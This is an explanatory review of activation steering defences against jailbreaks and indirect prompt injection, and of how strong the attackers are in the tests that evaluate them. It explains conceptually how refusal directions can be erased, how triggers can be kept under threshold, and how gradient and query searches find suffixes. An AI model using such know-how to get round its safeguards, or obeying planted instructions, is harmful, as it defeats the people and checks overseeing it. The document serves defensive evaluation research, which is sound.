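# What attackers are assumed to know when activation steering defences are tested

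## What is an activation steering defence, and what might an attacker know about it?

An activation steering defence is a rule that changes the numbers a large language model computes as it runs, so that the model refuses harmful requests or ignores instructions planted in the text it reads. It leaves the model's trained weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining and is quick to set up. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) estimate that most of their experiments can be replicated in under an hour.

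Activation steering defences guard against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no direct contact with the model, but puts instructions in a web page or email so that a model working as someone's assistant will fetch the text and obey them.

Papers that propose steering defences tend to report that few attacks succeed, but they assume very different attackers. One paper's attacker may reuse old jailbreak prompts, while another's has a complete copy of the defence.

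### What the rule edits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called its activation. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it, and the activation that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Anyone who runs the model can change an activation at an intermediate layer, which changes the later computations that depend on it.

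The change that matters most here comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector. They computed one such vector for every layer and each token position just after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on a validation set. Erasing that direction from the activations at all layers largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, a Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

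This vector is the refusal direction: the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the request was harmful, whereas Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, sort by what the model actually did. For a chat model that refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, the two sortings come out much the same. The basic steering edit is then

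h′ = h + λr, with r = (mean activation on refused prompts) − (mean activation on answered prompts)

where h is the activation before the edit, h′ the activation after it, r the refusal direction at that layer and λ a number that sets the strength. A larger λ brings more refusals.

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction accounts for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes several refusal directions and breaks them down into finer features to see how much they overlap. A steering defence can work in either case, since a vector may push a model toward refusing without accounting for all of its refusal behaviour.

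Steering against prompt injection uses similar arithmetic but with the opposite sign. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) computes a "treat this as an instruction" direction as the difference in mean activations between episodes in which a model followed an embedded instruction and episodes in which it resisted one. The defence subtracts that direction from the activations of text returned by tools, then rescales each activation to its original length.

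### Fixed, triggered and learned rules

Some rules apply the formula above unchanged, adding the same vector to every input. This can block attacks but leave the model nearly useless. When Sheng and colleagues added their refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused every jailbreak in all seven of their attack sets. But the share of harmless questions it answered in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, fell from 92.4% to 4%. CounterSteer is also a fixed rule, but it edits only tool output, so it does not affect the user's own words.

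Other rules add the vector only when a trigger fires. In CAST, the system of Lee and colleagues, a "condition vector" represents a class of prompts, such as harmful ones. While the model reads the prompt, CAST measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector (by cosine similarity). If the value crosses a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector on all later steps. Both vectors come from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in the contrasting examples, so they differ slightly from a plain difference of means. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, all three models scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems, apparently because the trigger misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. An attacker can also target the trigger itself, since CAST doesn't add the refusal vector if a prompt stays under the threshold.

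A learned rule computes the edit from the activation. AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, replaces r with Δh, where Δ is a matrix fitted in advance. The method aims to keep Δh close to zero on harmless prompts by restricting Δ to directions in which harmless activations barely extend (their null space). Within that restriction, it fits Δ by regularised least squares so that Δh should be close to r on malicious prompts. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network that assigns high values to activations in a refusing state. At run time, its rule moves the activation several small steps in directions that increase the network's output, so both the direction and the size of the edit depend on the starting activation.

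A few published edits fit none of these descriptions. For example, *Angular Steering*, a comparison method in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector to it.

Circuit breakers often appear in the same comparison tables as steering defences, but they change the model's weights instead of editing its activations as it runs. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrain the model using small trainable add-ons to its weights. On text that evokes harmful output, the training pushes the model's activations toward a right angle with those of the original model. On ordinary text, it penalises any drift from the original activations. An attacker who has the weights of a circuit-breaker model therefore has the entire defence, whereas a steering defence also has parts outside the weights (a vector,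 a strength, perhaps a threshold) that a provider might keep secret. The broader term latent-space defence covers both, along with detectors that read activations and raise an alarm.

### Knowledge, capability and budget

A threat model specifies the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Papers on language models often reduce all of this to "white-box" or "black-box", and frequently omit the attacker's resources. For steering defences, it helps to separate what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they can use.

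An attacker may know some parts of a defended system but not others. They may know the base weights because the model is open, and the method because the defence paper describes it and the code is public. They can easily know both without knowing the deployed vector, its strength or the layers where it acts.

How much an attacker knows does not determine how much they can change. Russinovich's attacker knows the weights, the algorithm, the steered layers, the nominal strength and the samples used to fit the vector, but cannot alter the system prompt or the user's message, and can only place text where one of the assistant's tools will pick it up. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), a study of how steering for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards, the attacker can type any prompt and adapt it to the replies, but sees no activations and has no access to the steering mechanism.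 *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines a jailbreak defence that reads activations. The attacker there can see the concept directions and detection thresholds but cannot change the weights or the defender's calibration data.

Attackers with the most access can edit a model's activations or weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that a simple weight change that stops every layer from writing along the refusal direction has exactly the same effect as erasing that direction at run time. An attacker who can make this change does not need a specially crafted prompt. Few steering papers claim to stop these attackers, and Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not count as breaking the defence, even if the attack is useful to know about.

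Attackers also have a budget, which can mean queries, optimisation steps or people. The simplest way to use it is to repeat the request. If each attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that when p = 0.01, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, without any jailbreak and at a common default setting for randomness. By one way of judging the replies, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

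Automated searches take more resources. The best-known is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for text to append to a prompt using the model's gradients, which measure how each input token affects the output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard run as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find one 20-token suffix. Nguyen and colleagues ran 250 steps, but a results table would label both attacks "GCG". The remaining resource is people, and Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 of them for an online competition.

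### Five levels of access

Published tests of steering defences fall into five levels, sorted mainly by what the attacker has to work with.

| Level | What the attacker works with | Contact with the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Attack prompts from earlier collections | Replays them unchanged |
| Transferred attack | Another model, often the undefended one, on which the search runs | Tries the finished prompts |
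| Query attack | The defended model's outputs and nothing else | Sends inputs, reads replies, adjusts |
| Attack through a rebuilt defence | Public weights and the published recipe, enough to make a copy of the defence | Tries the prompts that beat the copy |
| Full white-box attack | Weights, activations, gradients, and the deployed rule with its settings | Optimises directly through the rule |

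Here the defended model is the model with its steering rule switched on, and the undefended model is the same one without it. Most of the difficulty in reading these papers comes from the difference between the two. A team can run GCG with complete access to the undefended model's weights, paste the resulting suffixes into the defended model and call the attack white-box, but this is a transferred attack because the search ran without the steering rule. Chen and colleagues report both a transferred attack and a stronger one, which uses the trained steering network to search for suffixes that the network steers only weakly.

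An attack is adaptive when someone designs or optimises it against the particular defence under test. An attack transferred from the undefended model is therefore not adaptive, but a query attack is if the defended model's replies guide the search. An attacker can also mount an adaptive attack without the provider's help by rebuilding the defence. Russinovich tested this with an attacker who reran his published pipeline on public weights, regenerated the training labels and optimised the attack through the resulting copy. In a separate test, he gave a second attacker the exact deployed vector and strength. If the second attacker did much better than the first, some of the protection would have depended on secrecy.

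The table nearly ranks ideal attackers by strength, since someone with the whole defence can also send queries or replay old prompts. But a test measures only one search with one budget, and a long query search can beat a weak gradient search. There is a hint of this in Russinovich's own results, where a query search succeeded on 3 of 18 samples, while gradient attacks through the exact vector compromised at most 2 of 52 episodes. The two test sets differ and the counts are tiny, so these results don't firmly establish which attack is better. Still, Nasr and colleagues regard current gradient attacks on language models as generally unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly. So a defence that passes a white-box test may have met a weaker attacker than one that passed a long query search.

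### Why the attacker should know the design

Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle and comes from an 1883 work on cryptography. Designs leak, or other people work them out, so a system that is safe only while its design is secret will not stay safe for long. The principle does allow secrets, as long as they are more like a key than a design.

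Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret that a defence may rely on. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. Fresh randomness on each run meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to a classifier's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A steering vector is applied inside the model, where a user cannot do this subtraction. But if the weights and the method for computing the vector are public, an attacker can compute a close approximation without querying the system.

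The most often repeated version of the norm that a defence needs testing against someone who knows about it comes from that same 2019 paper, which drew on work from the previous two years, some of it by the same researchers. The paper was mainly about image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool, and a run of defences that new attacks broke soon after publication. It argues that calling a defence robust means claiming that no attack in the threat model works, and that a test can support this claim only by trying hard to find one that does. Running existing attacks with default settings is a weak test, because researchers tuned them against older defences and they may fail on a new one for mundane technical reasons.

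The 2019 paper therefore concludes that withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence, known in the literature as a "zero-knowledge" attacker, is "an absolute bare-minimum" and gives no reason to expect the defence to survive further attacks. Carlini and Wagner, who was not an author in 2019, ran tests of this kind in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even there. According to the 2019 paper, both regret not having made that purpose explicit and discourage others from citing their work to support the zero-knowledge assumption.

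Many real attackers don't know about the defence. Somebody who copies a jailbreak prompt from a website has no idea what a steering vector is, and a fixed set of attacks represents that person fairly well. Such tests therefore seem worth running, and a defence that fails them is inadequate. But passing them is only evidence that the defence works against people who copy prompts, not that it is robust in general. Nasr and colleagues think that language model researchers have mostly forgotten this lesson.

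### How the tests keep score

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, where an attempt usually means one goal pursued with the full budget. For n goals with up to K responses each, Nguyen and colleagues define it as the number of goals for which at least one response passes the judge, divided by n. The rate therefore depends on K, so rates calculated with different K measure different things. The defence success rate is 100% minus the attack success rate.

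A person or a program has to judge whether an attack reached its goal. For prompt injections, a program can often check whether the assistant took the planted action, though Russinovich distinguishes a loose reading (the assistant did the sort of thing the attacker wanted) from a strict one (it delivered the attacker's exact text). Jailbreaks are harder to judge. The oldest method counts a reply as a success unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Nguyen and colleagues applied it to an attack that translates requests into languages like Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got a success rate of 96.0%. A judge that also checked whether the reply was useful gave 2.7%. Of the 50 final replies from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

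That stricter judge followed the StrongREJECT instructions, which come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A second language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5, which the method then converts to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

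so a refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees enthusiastically and contains nothing. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale; StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a later comparison with human labels, also finds that it does well across two data sets. The difference is likely to matter for steering in particular. A vector that is too strong can reduce a model to babble, and babble contains no apology, so a phrase-matching judge would book it as a successful attack.

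Papers print both StrongREJECT averages and attack success rates as percentages, although the first is a mean grade and the second is the share of attacks that succeed. Chen and colleagues, for instance, report StrongREJECT averages in their tables but call them attack success rates in the summary. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a success rate from the grades by counting every score above 0.5 as a success.

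Relative reduction is the proportion by which a defence lowers the attack success rate. It equals one minus the ratio of the rate with the defence to the rate without it.

In an invented example, a team sends 200 harmful requests to a model with and without a defence. The undefended model complies with 120 and the defended model with 12. The attack success rate therefore falls from 60% to 6%, the defence success rate is 94%, and the relative reduction is 1 − 6/60, or 90%. If each of the 12 harmful replies scores 0.75 on StrongREJECT and the other 188 score 0, the average is 0.045, which might appear in a table as 4.5%. Now suppose the undefended model had complied with only 15 requests and the defended model still complied with 12. The defence success rate would still be 94%, but the relative reduction would be only 20%, because the model was already refusing nearly everything without the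 defence.

A relative reduction is reliable only to the extent that the two attack success rates it compares were measured with the same requests, judge and budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are not matched in this way. A ratio is more reliable when both rates come from the same paper's experiment than when the baseline comes from another paper.

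## Which attackers do published steering defences face in their tests?

Most attacks in papers on steering defences are older than the defence they test. Of seven papers that measure how well steering stops harmful replies, only three include an attack found by searching with the steering rule in place. The other four use known jailbreaks, an attack that adapts to the model's replies, or plain harmful questions.

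That count depends on what "adaptive" means, and researchers use the word loosely. In the table below, an attack counts as adaptive only if someone optimised it against the defended model with the steering rule running during the search.

The seven papers were hand-picked rather than found through a systematic search, so "three in seven" does not estimate the proportion in the field. The sample includes AlphaSteer, *Steering Beyond the Support*, CounterSteer and four others. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that changes its strength with each prompt. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) examines whether amplifying a single learned feature makes a small model safer. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) and *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and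 colleagues, 2025) use steering mainly to learn how jailbreaks work. In all seven, the people who built the steering rule also ran the attacks on it.

| Paper | Year | Attacks in the tests | Search through the defence? | Score | Strongest access tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2024 | Collections of unsafe prompts; multi-turn conversations | Only through the model's replies | Refusal rate; attack success rate | Query attack |
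| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | Seven families of jailbreak prompts | No | Defence success rate | Fixed attack set, perhaps transferred |
| Kirch and colleagues | 2025 | 100 plain harmful requests | No | Attack success rate | No jailbreak at all |
| Sheng and colleagues | 2025 | Seven families of jailbreak prompts, three further collections, one GCG search | Yes, on one model | Defence success rate | Full white-box |
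| Ball and colleagues | 2026 | 20 prompts of each type that had already worked | No | Attack success rate | Transferred attack |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Transferred suffixes; suffixes searched for with the steering network | Yes | Average StrongREJECT score | Full white-box |
| Russinovich | 2026 | Instructions planted in tool output, from query and gradient searches | Yes | Attack success rate, strict and loose | Full white-box |

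The strongest attacker tested has full white-box access in three papers, uses a query attack in one, and uses fixed or transferred prompts in two. One paper tests no jailbreak. Only Russinovich also tested an attacker who rebuilds the defence from its published method.

### Prompts from before the defence

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that a single steering strength suits some jailbreaks and not others. Their rule is

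h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

where v₁ points toward refusal and v₂ toward compliance. Both strengths depend on the prompt. AdaSteer measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction, and how far along a second direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It puts each position into a straight-line formula (strength = slope × position + constant) with a cap at either end. The further a prompt lies from refusal, the harder the rule pushes toward refusing; the more harmless it looks, the harder the rule pushes toward answering.

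They tested this on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), with seven families of jailbreak. Each family wraps 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. One is AIM, a role-play prompt that tells the model to ignore ethics. Two others, GCG and AutoDAN, use automated searches to produce prompts, and AutoDAN evolves readable ones with a genetic algorithm. The other four hide the request in things like ciphers, LaTeX tables or languages that are rare in training data. The team tuned the formulas on four role-play prompts from the top five on a jailbreak-sharing website. AIM was the remaining prompt in that top five, so at least one test family closely resembles the tuning data.

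None of these prompts targets AdaSteer's steering rule, which looks like its most exposed part. An attacker who knew the rule would want a harmful prompt that it treats as harmless, because AdaSteer would then push the model toward answering. Zhao and colleagues report no search for such prompts. They do report that on Qwen2.5 the harmfulness direction barely separated jailbreaks from harmless inputs, even though no attacker was targeting it, and that AdaSteer worked on that model because of further tuning.

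Ball and colleagues built a different kind of vector by comparing the model's activations on 282 harmful requests with and without a given jailbreak wrapped around each one, then averaging the differences. Subtracting this average at every token should undo the jailbreak's effect. For each type of jailbreak, they then replayed 20 prompts that had already worked on the undefended model, so the undefended success rate is 100% by construction and each prompt accounts for five percentage points. This suits their question of whether a vector from one type of jailbreak would stop another type, but the resulting rates can't be compared directly with those of a paper whose undefended model resisted half the prompts.

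Some of those replayed prompts end in GCG suffixes specific to the prompt and the model, so the table lists the test as a transferred attack. Ball and colleagues also steered with a random vector of the same length, a useful and easy control that checks whether any disturbance of that size would stop a jailbreak.

Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained small classifiers (probes) to predict from a prompt's activations whether the attempt would succeed. They then steered activations in the direction the probe associated with failure. They report that this defensive steering performs about as well as safety fine-tuning, but they tested it on 100 plain requests with no jailbreak applied. The defence might well have done worse against jailbreaks, since the probes often did poorly on attack methods held out of their training. On most models,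 their average accuracy on these methods was below 70%, where chance is 50%.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the sixth layer of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 32 out of 24,576. To find a refusal feature, they looked at which features were active when the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then tested the candidates and held the best one at a high value on every prompt.

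Besides two collections of single prompts, the team ran Crescendo, an attack that works toward a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. Each turn builds on the model's previous reply, so in a live conversation the attack gets some feedback from the steered model. It is therefore a query attack, but only a weakly adaptive one, because nobody designed it with steering in mind. The team ran Crescendo on five topics with Phi-3 Mini, and tested its second model, Llama 3.1 8B, only with single prompts.

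### What "GCG" and "adaptive" stand for

Attack names give little information about a test. Sheng and colleagues used the same three models as Zhao and colleagues and six of the same seven attack families, and both used 100 requests from AdvBench. Yet without any defence, Qwen2.5 7B blocked 22% of the GCG prompts in Sheng's test and 88% in Zhao's. For AIM prompts, it blocked 25% and 92%. Since the model and attacks are nominally the same, the difference must come from the prompts, the judging or the set-up.

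In the appendices that list their attacks, neither Zhao and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues name the model that the GCG search ran on. Zhao and colleagues generated their prompts with EasyJailbreak, a toolkit that bundles many attack methods. Sheng and colleagues print an AutoDAN prompt that addresses the model as "qwen-7b-chat", an earlier Qwen model, although they were testing Qwen2.5. This may be a leftover label in the software, or someone may have searched on the older model and reused the prompts. Either way, the GCG column in such a table probably records a fixed or transferred attack, while "GCG" in the appendix to the same paper can mean a search through the defence.

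The AdaSteer and AlphaSteer papers use "adaptive" in at least three senses. In the AdaSteer paper it describes the defence, which adapts its strength to the prompt; the attacker does not adapt. In the AlphaSteer paper, Sheng and colleagues call AdvPrompter, one of their extra attacks, "adaptive" because a second language model writes the suffixes, but they don't describe any search against AlphaSteer in that test. They later use "adaptive white-box" for a GCG attack that does run through AlphaSteer, and this is the only test counted as an adaptive attack in the table.

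To keep AlphaSteer from memorising the test, Sheng and colleagues excluded every test attack family and test request from the fitting data, and they found very little textual overlap between the two sets. This supports their claim that the defence generalises to new kinds of jailbreak. But the attacks in their main tests were made without any knowledge of the defence, whereas a determined attacker would try to learn how it works.

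### Where the adaptive test sits

The AlphaSteer paper reports its only adaptive attack in an appendix. Sheng and colleagues gave GCG full access to the steering method and ran it for 200 steps on Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, with a fixed refusal vector, and with AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer did best, blocking 95.5% of the attempts. When the main text refers to that appendix, it gives model sizes and other analyses as examples of the contents but doesn't mention the attack.

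The adaptive test covers only one of the paper's five models, counting two smaller Llamas in another appendix. It would be risky to assume the same result for the others, because AlphaSteer fits a separate matrix for each model and uses a different strength (0.5 on Llama 3.1, 0.45 on Qwen2.5 and 0.14 on Gemma 2). The adaptive test also leaves out the four published methods that AlphaSteer beats in the main comparison, including CAST and circuit breakers. The main table therefore ranks the defences against old prompts, and Sheng and colleagues offer no evidence on whether that ranking would hold against a search through each defence.

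The AlphaSteer test deserves some credit because the paper's appendix gives what the attacker had access to and how many steps the search ran. Zhao and colleagues published in the same year, on the same models, and ran no adaptive attack.

### Defences that rivals test

The table has no rows for CAST, Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote because their numbers in these papers come from researchers who reran them as baselines for competing defences. Surgical removes the part of a steering vector that makes models refuse harmless questions, and Jailbreak Antidote adjusts only a small part of the activation. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier work on finer-grained steering, including CAST, focused on plain harmful prompts and left jailbreaks mostly unexplored. If so, these reruns are an important source on how well CAST defends against jailbreaks.

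They disagree wildly. AIM is the best attack for checking this, since it is a fixed text into which the tester pastes a request, and no search is involved. On Gemma 2 9B the two teams report these shares of AIM prompts blocked:

| Defence on Gemma 2 9B | Sheng and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 3% | 6% |
| Surgical | 2% | 99% |
| CAST | 91% | 8% |

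Surgical is almost perfect in one paper and useless in the other, and CAST is the reverse. Differences in prompts or judging can't easily explain this, because the two papers report nearly the same results for the undefended model. The papers also share three authors, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to rival research groups with different habits.

The most likely cause is configuration. Each team has to choose the layers, the strength and (for CAST) the threshold of somebody else's method, and a stronger setting blocks more attacks but spoils more ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied the settings of Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote on Llama 3.1. A baseline in a steering paper therefore reflects one team's choice of settings and should not be treated as the published defence's own result, regardless of how strong the attacker was.

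The two teams also differ, to a smaller extent, in how they judge replies. Both report a "defence success rate" with GPT-4o as the judge, but they ask it different questions. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the reply explicitly rejects the request, so nonsense should count as a failure of the defence. Sheng and colleagues make the judge choose between "reject" and "jailbreak", and neither clearly fits nonsense. They print one example in which the request is encoded as a string of letters and digits, and the model with a fixed refusal vector replies with a similar string that decodes to gibberish. The fixed vector has a perfect score on that attack family in their main results, so if the example was part of the scored set, the judge counted gibberish as a successful defence.

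### Threat models, stated and implied

CounterSteer has the fullest threat model of the seven papers. Russinovich lists what the attacker knows and where the attacker can write. In most of the other papers, readers have to infer the threat model from the list of attacks.

Zhao and colleagues come close to a formal definition of the attacker. They write a jailbreak as s′ = A(s₀), where s₀ is a harmful request, A is an attack method and s′ is the finished prompt. The formula includes the attacker's goal but not the attacker's knowledge or budget, and it leaves out the defence. An adaptive attack would need something like s′ = A(s₀, D), where D is the defended model, because the best prompt depends on the defence it has to get past. The original formula matches the paper's tests, since none of the seven families of prompt depends on AdaSteer, but it fits less well with the paper's claim that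 AdaSteer adapts to emerging attack strategies.

Sheng and colleagues state the attacker's access only for the appendix test, where they write that GCG "has full access to the steering method". For the main results, readers have to infer that the attacker has a set of jailbreak prompts and does not know about AlphaSteer.

O'Brien and colleagues imply a hosted setting, since they write about organisations that deploy models for the public and treat steering as something the operator does. They discuss people with direct access to the weights only as potential misusers, who could amplify a harmful feature instead of the refusal feature. In their view, this does not add to the existing danger, because such people can already remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

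Papers leave the attacker's budget unstated more often than any other assumption, and in several it is tiny. Sheng, Zhao and their colleagues had the model pick its most probable next token every time, as did Ball and colleagues by default, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. This is a sensible way to make an experiment repeatable, but it rules out the easiest attack, which is sending the same prompt again.

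### Reasons for testing weaker attackers

Some researchers weren't trying to prove a defence, so they had good reason not to test against a cleverer attacker. Kirch and colleagues say their goal is to understand how jailbreaks succeed, not to build better attacks or defences. Ball and colleagues use steering as an experiment on causes. If subtracting one jailbreak's vector stops another jailbreak, the two probably share a mechanism, whether or not a cleverer attacker could get round the subtraction. These results are a problem only when somebody else cites them as evidence of robustness.

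O'Brien and colleagues cite research holding that adversarial training and filtering can't, in practice, defend against every attack, so they want to build methods that don't depend on the attack. This is appealing because a refusal feature found from one request about a Molotov cocktail also increased refusals for many other kinds of harm. But an attacker can still study an "attack-agnostic" rule after it is built, and a rule that is the same for every prompt seems, if anything, easier to study.

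None of these teams gives limited computing power as the reason for its choice of attacks, though one would expect it to be. Zhao and colleagues mention it, but to explain why they tested no larger models. Searching for new attacks against each defence would still take a lot of computing. Sheng and colleagues' main comparison has three models, seven systems (the undefended model and six defences), seven attack families and 100 requests, or 14,700 replies. Replacing only the GCG prompts with a fresh search for each request on each system, for all three models, would have taken 2,100 searches. At the 256,000 queries that Nasr and colleagues give for a standard GCG run, that is more than 500 million queries, for a team that ran its experiments on a single graphics card.

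This does not justify leaving the search out altogether. A team could run it with 20 requests against one or two of the strongest defences, and would learn more about the attackers it worries about than by testing an eighth family of old prompts.

A better argument for fixed prompts is that they make systems easier to compare. When every system faces the same 100 prompts, any difference in score comes from the systems or their configuration. A search gives each system its own prompts, and a bad search can make a weak defence look strong. But giving each system the same search budget is as fair as giving each the same prompts, as in the AlphaSteer appendix, where each of the three versions gets 200 steps. Fixed prompts also favour whichever method happens to suit them, and old jailbreaks are a sample of what worked on models without steering.

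The remaining argument for a fixed set of prompts is realism, since it does represent the many people who only copy prompts. None of the four teams whose strongest test falls short of white-box access makes this argument at any length. It deserved more discussion because it holds only for a service that keeps its weights private, and anyone can download the open models in these tests.

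## What do known jailbreaks and attacks built on the undefended model show?

Replaying a fixed attack set against a defended model measures coverage, or how many known attacks the defence stops. Coverage depends heavily on whether the defence's builders fitted it to similar prompts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues tested this on AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' learned rule. They fitted it to Mistral 7B v2 four times, adding more jailbreak families to the training prompts each time, and ran every version against the same six families. GPTFuzz and FewShot, like AutoDAN, use long templates. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model answers it. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 100, where lower means less harmful help.

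| Jailbreaks in the training prompts | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 63.34 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 |
| GCG | 8.78 | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.12 | 1.89 | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.43 | 1.52 | 4.21 | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 |
| All six | 8.22 | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 |

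With only GCG in the training prompts, AlphaSteer cut the GCG score from 63.34 to 8.78. Scores for the other five families fell by 37% to 54%, but PAIR was still at 38.47 and TAP at 41.26. Adding AutoDAN cut the AutoDAN score from 35.78 to 1.89 but changed the PAIR score by only one point. Adding GPTFuzz likewise sharply lowered the GPTFuzz score and had little effect on the others. PAIR and TAP fell to between 7 and 8 only in the last version, when Chen's team added PAIR, TAP and FewShot together, so we can't tell whether adding PAIR alone would have been enough to cover TAP, which works in a similar way.

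Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering mostly memorises corrections for the jailbreaks in its training set. The table is consistent with this, although they used one model, added the families in one order, and were promoting a competing method. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the original AlphaSteer paper, where Sheng and colleagues kept every test family out of the fitting data and still got good results. The two teams used different models and fitting prompts, so both results could be right.

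Training prompts also affect how to read comparison tables. In their main results on Mistral, Chen and colleagues give AlphaSteer an average of 5.86 over the six families and their own method 5.26. AlphaSteer's six scores are identical to those in the last row above, so its training prompts included every test family, while their own method was trained without jailbreak prompts. This favoured AlphaSteer, whose average would have been 28.37 with GCG alone.

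Their method creates artificial jailbreaks inside the model instead of relying on a list of jailbreaks. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, and looks for directions that, when added at an early layer, cause large and consistent changes at a later one. Training then alternates between finding directions that produce states the current steering rule corrects poorly and updating the rule to correct them. Of 512 such directions on Mistral, an average of 267 per harmful request pushed the StrongREJECT score above 50. This probably gives broader coverage than any collection of prompts, but some prompts may still produce activations that none of the directions reach. The six-family test can't detect that gap, so the adaptive GCG attack that the team ran on the same Mistral model, discussed later, is a better check.

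Detectors that read activations depend on their example prompts in much the same way. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied one such detector, MTK, in *Beyond AUROC*. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half of them malicious. On Llama 3 8B, at a setting meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 0.2% of SAA suffix attacks. When the team replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts that looked like SAA, MTK caught 100%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts made no difference.

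The gain came with a drop in average detection of the other eleven families, from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of both SAA (from 43.8% to 32.4%) and the other families (from 47.2% to 9.5%). Chen's team saw no such trade-off in AlphaSteer, where the GCG score stayed between 8 and 9 however many families were added alongside it.

### Where the search stops

A transferred attack comes from a search that ran on another model, and searches tend to stop once they have won.

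Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 5, where the score is the position of the request's activation along the refusal direction. A harmful request scores 9. An attacker with the undefended model's weights searches for a suffix that lowers the score, and stops as soon as the model complies, at 4.8. The defender then turns on steering that adds 1 to every score. The request with its suffix now scores 5.8, so the model refuses.

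Now suppose the attacker does this for ten harmful requests. Nine of the searches stop between 4.2 and 4.9, and one happens to overshoot to 3.5. All ten suffixes beat the undefended model, but only the one that reached 3.5 beats the defended model. The attack success rate falls from 100% to 10%, a relative reduction of 90%.

To beat the steering rule, an attacker needs a score below 4 before steering. Another fifty steps of search might achieve this for all ten requests, which would make the defence very weak, or the search might get stuck at 4.1 on most of them, which would make it good. The transferred attack succeeds 10% of the time in either case. It shows that the old stopping points no longer work, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by continuing the search.

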